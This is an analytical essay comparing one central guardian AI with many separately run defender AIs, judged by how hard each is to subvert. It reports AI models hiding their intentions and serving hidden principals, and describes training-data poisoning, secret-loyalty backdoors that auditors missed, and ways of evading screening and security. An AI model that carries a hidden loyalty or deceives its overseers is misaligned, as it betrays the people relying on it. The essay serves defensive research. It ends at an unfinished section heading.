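# One Central Guardian AI or Many Defenders: Which Is Harder for an Adversary to Subvert?

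## The two architectures and what it means to subvert them

Several writers on the long-term risks of technology have proposed using advanced AI to protect civilization from threats such as engineered pandemics, crippling cyberattacks and out-of-control AI systems by detecting them early and stopping them. They disagree about who should hold that power. One design is a central guardian, a single AI system that, with its operators and infrastructure, holds the main power to detect and stop catastrophic threats. The alternative is a set of distributed defenders, several AI systems under separate control that together do the guardian's job.

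Whichever design a society picks, anyone who wants to release the pandemic or seize power has a reason to attack its defences first, and gains most by turning those defences to their own use. It isn't obvious which design would resist this better. A single guardian can be given the best available protection, but an attacker has to capture only that one system, whereas many defenders would have to be captured separately unless they all run the same software. Nobody has built a central guardian, so the evidence has to come from computer security, AI research, game theory, and the history of rulers who split their security forces among rival commanders.

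### The central guardian

This design is usually traced to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

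The category includes a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing else could thwart it. Bostrom also describes a machine that stays almost invisible and only enforces certain background conditions, such as security, which is close to a central guardian. But a guardian could be more modest, answering to a government or coalition of governments that stays in charge of everything else, including taxes and borders.

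A central guardian could be an AI system run by an international agency in its own data centres. It would receive customers' orders to DNA-synthesis companies, traffic data from the major networks and reports from large computing sites, and it could block a shipment, cut off a server or send inspectors. Critics think a central guardian would need much more than this. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a Foresight Institute book chapter that argues against centralizing defence, contends that a world government with this job would have to monitor every individual in contact with potentially dangerous technology and eliminate threats quickly, which would take unprecedented surveillance and weaponry.

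Bostrom saw coordination as the attraction of a singleton. A single agency above independent powers could stop an arms race that all of them would rather avoid but may be unable to stop themselves. He also warned that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". In a divided world, a badly run state falls behind its neighbours, some of its people leave, outsiders may intervene and better ideas arrive from abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Bostrom also thought that a singleton might last forever once formed, if its surveillance and security technology suppressed internal challengers. His warning covers singletons that turn out bad for any reason. An adversary who subverted one would make it bad deliberately, and would then benefit from any permanence it had.

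### Distributed defenders

The other design goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, though his version was less distributed than its descendants. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) worried about microscopic machines that copy themselves. Such machines remain hypothetical, and molecular technology has not developed as he expected. He argued that a fixed wall would not hold against organized, intelligent opponents, so he proposed an "active shield" of automated machines that would fight dangerous replicators somewhat as white blood cells fight bacteria. In the next chapter, he extended the term to any automated or semi-automated system "designed to protect without threatening". His example was a space-based defence that would fire only at massed flights of missiles, whichever side launched them, and would not take daily orders from either side's generals.

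A shield like this has countless parts, but few parties control it. Drexler expected the leading democracies to build it, either jointly with other countries or alone, with other countries inspecting the key designs and components. Anyone who captured the design process could capture every part. Subversion is harder only if the defenders are separately controlled, so a thousand copies of one model under one agency are still a central guardian, however widely the agency spreads them. Early in 2001, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Active Shields/Paradox/Drexler on AI Shields* recognized that somebody would have to choose between one AI and several, but did not take a side, writing that "Multiple AIs might be a safer bet—and might not be."

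Later writers introduced separate control. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, recasts the shield as a "mutually-watching system of watchers". Each part monitors the others as well as the outside world, and if one malfunctions, the rest act against it at once. The design would be open to public inspection, and all parties would deploy it at the same time. The paper treats secure computing as a precondition for the scheme and accepts that the finished system would hold "an effective monopoly of force". The system would therefore have about as much total power as a guardian, but no single party would hold it.

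The Foresight Institute chapter develops the same idea under the name "multipolar active shields". It calls for a "mutually suspicious" system that works without assuming any component is incorruptible. Its closest model is a mutual defence pact in which each member deploys its own subsystem, and when one misbehaves, the others combine to restore the balance. The chapter also acknowledges a fear that an active shield might be "itself a permanent military takeover".

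A system of many defenders might consist of four governments and a public-health body, each running its own defensive AI with its own staff, budget and off switch. Each could act alone in its own territory or sector, but drastic measures, such as cutting a country off from a network, would need several to agree. The threshold is the number of defenders, k out of n, that an attacker must subvert to reach a given goal.

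### Subversion, sabotage and theft

Subverting a defensive system means making it serve the attacker while it appears to work normally, whereas sabotaging it means making it weaker or useless without turning it to the attacker's ends. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) draws this distinction for AI models. A saboteur degrades what a model can do, which developers who track its performance will usually notice. A subverter plants behaviour that makes the model advance the attacker's interests. A guardian also includes people and sensors, so here both terms apply to the whole system. An attacker who blackmails the operators or feeds the system false readings can subvert it without changing the model.

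Stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, is different from subverting it. Security specialists separate confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping systems uncorrupted) and availability (keeping them running), and theft breaches only confidentiality. The original model keeps working for its owners as before. Theft can still make subversion easier, because the thief can study the copy at leisure. Banerjee and Aarne similarly point out that attackers can more easily get past the filters developers use to screen training data if they know how those filters work.

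They sort the subversion of models into three grades, starting with systematic ideological bias, where a model favours, say, one government's view of the world. A defender with this bias could rate one country's laboratories as less suspicious than another's. Because the bias is always present, evaluators can find it by asking about sensitive subjects repeatedly, although they may not agree on what a neutral answer would look like.

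A basic backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until a trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a particular marking on the battlefield and then fails to engage. The drone would pass any test that didn't include the marking. Backdoors already exist outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that the Chinese company DeepSeek used it in training its R1 model, and that users could then get around the model's safety restrictions.

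The most serious of the three is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition deliberately put into an AI model to advance a particular actor's interests. In the form that worries Banerjee and Aarne most, the model needs no trigger, works for its hidden principal in any situation, and adapts to avoid detection. The attacker may use the same method to install a secret loyalty as to install a backdoor, and the difference lies in how capable the model is. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term more broadly for any model whose outputs or actions advance an undisclosed principal's interests, which includes some models with backdoors. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) treats secret loyalty as a matter of degree, which depends on how wide a range of conditions activates the loyalty and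 how far the attacker fixed the resulting actions in advance.

According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) have already built the narrow kind of secret loyalty by training versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of downloadable models, to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who had a realistic amount of access and could only question the models could not tell them from clean ones. Asking the models outright never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. The agenda also cites Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in July 2025 was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, so the case is weak evidence about deliberate loyalties, but better evidence that a company can release a model that leans towards one person without planning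 to.

It is less clear whether a model could scheme on an attacker's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne judged in early 2026 that models lacked the situational awareness and agency to do it, but might gain both soon. They also cite experiments in which models hid their intentions from their developers. Their estimate is already old for this field, and a defence meant to last for decades cannot rely on it.

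All three grades leave the defender running, which is why subversion is usually worse than an outage. When a defender goes down, its operators notice, warn others, fall back on older methods and start repairs. When an attacker has subverted it, the same operators see no alerts and assume they are safe. The attacker can also use the defender's capabilities, including its authority to block, search and accuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an extreme case in which autonomous military robots pass their security tests and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. An attacker who destroyed those robots would weaken the army but would not gain control of a military force.

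Recovery is harder as well. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional episode in which foreign intelligence officers compromise a popular AI coding agent and nobody finds out for nine months. By then every system the agent helped update is suspect, and governments and companies have to rewrite the software because they cannot tell safe code from poisoned code. If a defensive system were compromised, its operators could likewise no longer trust anything it had cleared since the compromise, and they might not know when that was.

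However, a group that wants to release a pathogen may need to disable the defences for only a week, and sabotage is enough for that.

### Costs, gains and three attackers

Owners can make a system harder to subvert by spending on its security, which is called hardening. For instance, they can require several people to approve any change to the model, or regularly check that the model in service matches an approved copy. They have to protect the attack surface, which is all the people, machines, software and data through which an attacker could compromise the system. The attack surface of an AI system is very large because it includes the training data, which can run to trillions of words and word fragments from sources the owner does not control.

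A high cost alone may not deter an attacker. Return on attack is the attacker's expected gain divided by the cost of the attack, or pG/C for an attack that costs C and has probability p of winning a prize worth G. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guardian costs ten times as much to attack as an ordinary defender, but control of it is worth fifty times as much. If both attacks are equally likely to succeed, attacking the guardian still yields five times the return. However, the ratio matters only to attackers who can raise C, no matter how large G is.

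Several defenders can also be easier to attack than they appear if they have a shared component, meaning a supplier, program, dataset, model or key on which several of them depend. Banerjee and Aarne recommend, in a footnote, that governments buy AI from more than one developer and have employees use the different systems to check each other's work, so that if an attacker compromises one developer, the others' models remain trustworthy. This is distributed defence on a small scale, and it works only to the extent that the developers share nothing the attacker has tampered with. Poisoned text on the public web, for example, could end up in all their training data.

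How much this matters depends on who is attacking. Banerjee and Aarne classify attackers by identity: nation-states, insiders, terrorist organizations, and AI agents whose goals have drifted from their developers' intentions. Sorting them by reach is more useful for comparing architectures.

The single-system attacker can compromise only one defensive system. Such an attacker could be an engineer with a grievance and access to the training process, or a chief executive with the authority to override security rules. Banerjee and Aarne think the chief executive case deserves particular scrutiny.

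The supplier attacker can compromise one supplier, such as a training-data vendor, a cloud provider or a model developer. This attacker does little better than the single-system attacker if the defenders share no suppliers, but may subvert all of them if they license the same model.

The campaign state can sustain a long operation against several targets, using professional hackers, recruited insiders and software flaws that the makers do not yet know about. Banerjee and Aarne point out that even states have a limited stock of such flaws, may be unwilling to use them up on lesser targets, and risk retaliation if someone traces the attack back to them. Drexler did not intend his shields to face such an opponent. He thought the leading force would probably use its head start to keep rivals from catching up, so the shields would only have to deal with what attackers could gather in secret inside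 the protected territory. A defence that has to coexist with hostile great powers cannot assume its attackers will be so limited.

Judging which architecture is harder for these attackers to subvert takes five steps. First, the analyst estimates how hard it would be to subvert a single guardian that has all the hardening its owners can afford. Second, they estimate the difficulty of subverting separate defenders, which depends on how many the attacker must subvert and how well each owner can protect its own. Third, they look for what the defenders share, because a common supplier can let an attacker subvert several of them with the effort of one attack. Fourth, they compare the two architectures for each attacker separately, since a design that stops the single-system attacker may suit the campaign state very well. Finally, they choose a design, which can be a mixture of the two.

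## What it takes to subvert one hardened guardian

The main security argument for concentration is that the owners of a single guardian could spend all their security money on one perimeter, hire the best specialists available, and ask a government for the protection it gives its own secrets. Five separately owned defenders would have to divide the money and compete for the same specialists. The fullest discussion of this argument is about a related question, whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

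### One perimeter or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson thought that, all else being equal, a single project would be more secure than several competing ones. They expected it to have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. They also expected it to have more money than any one competitor would, and thought its closeness to the US government would probably give it access to the strongest protection the state can offer.

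Hadshar and Davidson doubted that all else would be equal. A single project is a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it harder and start earlier, before its defences were finished. It would have fewer security systems to attack, but it could have more employees and buildings if it grew larger than the separate projects combined. Three laboratories with 100 employees each give a foreign intelligence service 300 people to approach, while a national project that had grown to 1,000 would give it more than three times as many. The government could also protect several projects by supplying the security itself or requiring companies to pay for it. Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but they could not tell whether this would outweigh thieves' stronger motive to steal them. They thought centralizing was more likely to keep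 the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has both the skill and a strong motive.

Some readers of the note thought this understated the case for a single project. One replied that the comparison should hold capability fixed. A model that can help design a pathogen is worth the same to a thief whoever built it, this reader argued, so theft becomes less likely if a single project guards it better. The answer was that a rival government might conclude from the merger itself that AGI was decisive, and try harder to steal a model it would otherwise have left alone. Another reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more people could leak. A third questioned the point about size, since one project has one set of software libraries to check, while three projects have three slightly different sets.

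These arguments are all about the theft of weights, and some of them change when the attacker wants to subvert the system instead. A thief needs only one copy, so stealing the weights is only as hard as breaking into the least secure project. An attacker who wants to control a whole group of defenders will usually need to subvert more than the weakest one.

The reply about fixed capability is also much weaker for a guardian. A thief gains the model's capabilities, which don't depend on how many other projects exist, but a subverter also gains the authority that the owners have given the model. If the same model is put in charge of one country's ports and later of every country's, its capabilities stay the same but the reward for subverting it becomes far greater. The objection that a more valuable target attracts stronger attacks is therefore more serious for a central guardian than for the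 AGI project it was first raised against.

Subverting a model is easier than stealing it in one way and harder in another. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so its owners can hinder theft by limiting how much data leaves the building, whereas a subverter has to get something in, which may be very small. But a thief is finished once the copy is out, while a subverter's change has to survive every later test and retraining until it is needed. That gives the owners many chances to find it or erase it by accident.

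### How secure AI developers are now

The usual measure of AI security comes from RAND (2024), an American policy research organization. After interviewing 32 specialists, its researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. They also defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a system can withstand.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Independent layers of security |
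|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Not specified |
| SL3 | Operations by criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states (a plausible claim only) | Eight |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much effort the attacking state makes. The leading cyber powers can run SL4-level operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve SL5-level operations for a handful of targets, which would surely include a central guardian. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The specialists disagreed most about these upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold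 off anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

Developers are still well short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the first half of 2026, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place at Anthropic, including a rule that only approved programs may run. An older essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and accepted Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached SL2. On either estimate, a guardian with ordinary industry security would be vulnerable to any state willing to mount a serious campaign, and possibly to weaker attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorized group reached the model through an outside contractor's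 access.

A guardian's owners might do better than these companies because they would have no competitors. Strict security slows research, so a company that adopts it alone risks falling behind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it. A government could also pay for the security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to bring American AI systems to that level.

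The most detailed plan so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a task force that includes security staff from the AI companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of preparation and up to $1 billion. It would keep the model on a network with no outside connections, allow only signed code to run near the weights, and require two people for critical operations. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Without such an effort, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* expects AI to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

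RAND's study covers only the theft and copying of weights, while Thiergart and colleagues also set out to protect a model's integrity. But their design suits a laboratory, which can lock its best model away and have researchers come to it. It suits a guardian less well, because a guardian has to take in outside data constantly and send out commands that others will obey. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. One-way links and quarantined inputs would help, but somebody would still have to decide which inputs to believe.

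A large budget can also go to the wrong places. RAND's researchers stress that spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. If an attacker can choose among *m* routes with costs C₁ to Cₘ, the cost of subverting the guardian is the smallest of them:

C = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₘ)

Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking in through the network would cost an adversary $1 billion and recruiting an engineer would cost $20 million. Doubling the network security budget would not make the guardian harder to subvert until the owners had dealt with the risk of an engineer being recruited.

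These costs may also be lower than they look for a state. RAND notes that states with a standing hacking force reuse the tools they build, so one more operation costs much less than developing one from scratch. A guardian also has to withstand every attempt for as long as it is in charge. If attackers have a 1% chance of subverting it each year, and the years are independent, they have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once within 50 years.

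### People with legitimate access

Walls and encryption protect least against people who need access to do their jobs. The specialists RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, whether they acted alone, took bribes, gave in to blackmail, or applied for the job on a foreign intelligence service's instructions. The obvious remedy is to give fewer people access. Some specialists insisted that model weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens, but others thought such a drastic cut was neither feasible nor justified.

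A government-backed guardian would have an advantage in vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff screening, the highest of which includes interviews with candidates and their references, and would let people into the most sensitive areas only in pairs. They describe this as the closest a private employer can come to a government security clearance, and leave open whether it is close enough. A state can use real clearances and the legal powers behind them. Several small defenders run by companies or charities might have no equivalent.

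But clearances are designed for employees, and the people in charge are harder to constrain. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a chief executive can pass off unusual access as a business need and may influence the internal review that is supposed to catch it. Junior engineers have less authority but work directly with the training process, where their actions attract less notice. The law offers some deterrence, although Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has ruled on whether the main US computer-crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model through access they were entitled to.

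With a central guardian the problem is worse, because the head of the organization may answer to, or be, the head of a government. A state that protects the guardian also has access to it. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and that organizations will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services conduct operations at home. A president who wanted the guardian to overlook a particular militia could appoint a loyal director, who would then approve a change to the training data under the proper procedure.

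Some hardening would even help him. To limit what spies can learn, owners divide staff into compartments and keep details of the system secret, but both measures leave fewer people able to recognize an improper order. In Forethought's comparison of one project with several, Hadshar and Davidson thought that a single project could probably install a secret loyalty undetected more easily, because fewer independent experts would be able to expose it. The owners could split control of the guardian among several governments, though that would make it less central.

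An attack by this kind of insider costs little money but risks exposure, and that risk depends on who is allowed to look.

### Updates and suppliers

A guardian that never changed would be much easier to protect. The owners could examine it once at great length, record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, and check the running copy against it every hour. Banerjee and Aarne recommend fingerprints of this kind, signed at each stage of development, to stop anyone replacing a model with a poisoned one. They worry less about crude tampering with the weights, because developers save regular snapshots during training and record how well each one performs, so sudden damage is easy to notice.

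But a guardian's owners have to keep retraining it as pathogens, software and hostile AI systems change. Every new version needs a fresh approval, and a fingerprint only proves that the running model is the one somebody approved.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists three measures that together would give the owners a strong position: preventing anyone from swapping a deployed model, auditing each model after training, and keeping a tamper-proof record of everything that went into the training. By the note's guess, frontier companies were then doing only the audits reliably. If so, an attacker may not need to poison any data, because it could be easier to train a disloyal model separately and swap it in for the real one. According to the note, the full set of measures will more likely than not be in use by the time such attacks could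 be catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering easier.

In its gravest scenario, AI systems do nearly all AI research, and a secretly loyal model could tamper with the training of the next one to pass on its loyalty. The owners would then lose the advantage they otherwise get from retraining. A central guardian is especially exposed because it has only one line of successors, so an attacker who subverts one generation may never need to attack again. The owners could keep the guardian away from its successor's training, but they would then need other systems, or many more people, capable of doing the work.

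An adversary could also attack the guardian through its suppliers. Under RAND's scheme, an organization has to monitor its entire supply chain by SL3, including its air conditioners. At SL5 it should use only hardware and software that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. Nobody is close to this for advanced AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect a model even when the computer around them has been compromised, and they found that current commercial chips fall short. For instance, the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor, and manufacturers do not design commercial chips to resist physical attack.

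New security features take years to develop, so buyers have to influence the manufacturer's plans early. This is a point in favour of concentration, because one state-backed customer with a very large order would have more influence than five small ones. That customer would still have to trust the manufacturer. Where they can, Thiergart and colleagues avoid relying on a single manufacturer by requiring traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

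### Training data

An attacker who can place text on the public web may be able to influence a guardian during training, before its perimeter exists. Many researchers used to assume that this would get harder as models grew. Earlier experiments had given the attacker a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, and even a tiny share of hundreds of billions of words is too much to write in practice.

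*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each size on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

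The researchers deliberately chose a simple backdoor, a form of denial of service meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. They measured its effect by comparing the text's perplexity, a standard score of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 points meant the text was visibly damaged.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 points. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's when it trained on the standard amount. Within this range of sizes, attacking a larger model did not require more poisoned documents, even though the largest had seen over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

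In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. In one, they resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In another, they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it would comply when a request contained the trigger. The pattern held even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

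A guardian's owners therefore cannot dilute the poison by training a bigger model on more data. A larger data set also gives an attacker more places to hide 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than the smaller ones.

Planting a backdoor with 250 documents is much easier than subverting a guardian. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive all the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the German one. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than clearing one laboratory's orders while assessing everyone else's honestly, and the paper leaves open whether more complex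 behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that an attacker can install a sophisticated secret loyalty through public data, because the attacker cannot control which planted documents pass the filters or what the model learns from them. More precise control probably requires access to the later stages of training, where most of the data is private and, they suspect, companies vet it less carefully. An outsider may be able to plant something crude for very little money, and that may be enough for sabotage. But an attacker who wants the guardian to work for them intelligently still has to breach the company's security or recruit an insider.

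Screening the training data gives only limited protection. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which another AI model checked the data for poison. The experimenters told the checker exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to achieve, but it still failed to remove the poisoned examples. Thiergart and colleagues would quarantine all outside data until both software and people had reviewed it, but concede that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Rich owners, unlike poorer ones, could avoid the open web and train the guardian only on text whose origin they can trace. This might make the guardian less capable, and a guardian that knows less about the world could miss more threats.

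### Two well-protected targets

Nobody has tried to subvert a central guardian, but attackers have broken into places that were meant to be extremely secure, such as Iran's uranium enrichment plant near Natanz. The computer worm Stuxnet, which many people believe the United States and Israel created, reached machines there that had no connection to the internet. Keeping machines off the internet is the main protection proposed for SL5.

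Stuxnet reached the Natanz plant through contractors that the plant's operators trusted but that lacked the plant's defences. According to Kaspersky's *Stuxnet*, the attackers chose their first five victims deliberately. PCWorld's *First Stuxnet victims were five Iranian industrial automation companies* describes these as firms with likely ties to the nuclear programme. Threatpost's *Stuxnet’s First Five Victims Provided Path to Natanz* reports that the attackers targeted one company in Isfahan in 2009 and twice more in 2010.

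The damage was considerable but hard to attribute. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They treated Stuxnet as a possible cause but noted that this model of centrifuge often broke anyway, although not usually in such numbers. Security researchers discovered the worm only in June 2010, after it had spread out of control to other computers. A guardian that regularly made mistakes would give an attacker similar cover, because its operators would blame a few extra missed threats on its usual error rate.

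Natanz is good evidence that a state campaign can get across an air gap if suppliers regularly cross it. It is weaker evidence about subversion, because the attackers wanted to break machines, which takes a much shorter period of control than directing a guardian for years, and they did not have to change the behaviour of anything as complicated as an AI model. The probable attackers were also among the most capable in the world, so the case does not show what a criminal group or a lone engineer could do.

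The second target was Microsoft, which had far more money and expertise than the Iranian plant. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained one of the signing keys that the company's systems used to verify users' identities, which allowed them to pass as legitimate users. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the intrusion, reported in 2024 that the hackers had reached the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers had access to some accounts for at least six weeks.

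The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had intended to retire it in 2021. It was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the hackers use it to open government and business accounts too. Microsoft could not establish how or when they had obtained it. The Board concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found that other cloud providers had safeguards Microsoft lacked. The US State Department, a customer, was the first to notice anything wrong.

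The hackers used the key to read email, but a guardian would depend on similar keys to prove that an update is genuine or that a command to block a shipment came from it. Anyone who stole one could issue orders in the guardian's name without touching the model. Microsoft also had most of the advantages claimed for concentration, including a huge budget and some of the best security staff in the industry, yet one old key it had failed to retire gave the hackers a way into all 22 organizations.

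## How many separate defenders must fall, and how well each can be defended

How many distributed defenders an attacker must subvert, which is the threshold, depends on the goal.

Suppose seven governments each run a defensive AI. A group that wants to ship dangerous DNA out of one country needs to subvert only the defender that screens that country's orders. Through that defender, the group could also falsely accuse a laboratory of making a weapon, or read any private data the government lets the system see. But if the governments have agreed to require four votes to cut a country off from the network, anyone who wants to abuse that power has to subvert four defenders.

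We assume the best case for separation, in which the seven defenders are fully independent, so subverting one makes it no easier to subvert another. Defenders that rely on the same suppliers would do worse.

### When one failure is enough

The web has long depended on a security system with a threshold of one. When a browser connects to a bank, it needs a digital certificate proving that the site belongs to the bank. The certificate is signed by a certificate authority, an organization that browser makers trust. According to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, there were several hundred of these authorities, and any of them could vouch for any web address. MIT Technology Review's *Fake certificates reveal flaws in the Internet's security* put the number at about 650 in 2011.

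One of them was DigiNotar, a Dutch company that kept its main servers in a highly secured room, on a part of its network that nobody could reach directly from the internet. The official investigation, Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), found that an intruder entered the outer network on 17 June 2011, got to the protected part on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities and issued at least 531 false certificates.

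Somebody then used a false certificate for google.com to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, which may have exposed their passwords and the contents of their traffic. Neither Google's own security nor that of the other authorities made any difference. With so many authorities, even very good security at each would not have been enough. If each of 650 independent authorities had a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, there would be a 48% chance of at least one compromise.

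DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the damage. But the false Google certificate stayed in use until late August, when its contents became public. DigiNotar had kept its logs on the breached servers, and the intruder had tampered with them, so Fox-IT could not rule out further false certificates. Software makers had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, which hurt the Dutch government because its online services used DigiNotar certificates. Laurie reports that people in the Netherlands temporarily could not buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or purchase electricity on the international market. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

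Laurie and others at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can check and that can't be altered undetected. An authority submits each new certificate to the logs, browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request. A single compromised authority can still issue a false certificate, but to keep it hidden, an attacker must also control every log that the browser requires. Laurie's team wanted at least two logs for each certificate and five for the longest-lived, so an attacker would have to compromise at least three defenders, including the authority, to hide a false certificate.

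The logs help only if somebody reads them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for one of Cloudflare's own addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare runs some of the logs and a service that warns customers about such certificates, but it missed these until outsiders reported them. Fina said it had issued them for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not.

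DigiNotar was so dangerous because browsers accepted its certificates for websites in any country. If they had accepted them only for Dutch websites, the intruder could not have used them to impersonate Google. Owners of distributed defenders could likewise confine each one to its own territory. Some powers would be harder to confine, such as the power to issue a pathogen warning that every other country acts on automatically.

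### Reaching agreement when some defenders lie

Defenders must exchange messages to make joint decisions, and a subverted defender can send conflicting messages to different partners. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies this difficulty in computer systems by imagining generals who are camped around an enemy city and communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's plan.

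Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same plan if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was told to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

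A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, his lie is outnumbered two to one. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice.

Lamport and colleagues showed that coping with f traitors in general takes at least

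n = 3f + 1

generals. Their proof turns any larger problem into the smaller one. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one by each playing the part of two of the six, which is impossible.

Seven defenders can therefore tolerate two subverted members but not three. Three could make two of the honest defenders block a network while the other two leave it open, or keep all four from reaching a decision. Sabotaging the group this way takes fewer subverted defenders than the four needed to win a vote.

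The bound applies to what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages, which anyone passing them on can change. If everyone signs their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are, because a commander who signs two contradictory orders gives the lieutenants proof of treachery. Owners of distributed defenders should use signatures, but the protection lasts only while each defender keeps its signing key secret, which Microsoft failed to do. Signatures also don't stop four subverted defenders from voting the same way.

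An attacker can sometimes swing a vote by subverting fewer than four defenders. Lamport and colleagues noted that a few traitors can change a majority decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and thought that neither choice could then be called bad. This is too optimistic for defenders under attack, because the attacker can wait for an ambiguous outbreak or stage one. If two honest defenders misread the evidence, the attacker needs only two subverted ones to complete a majority.

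### Seven defenders that are each weaker than the guardian

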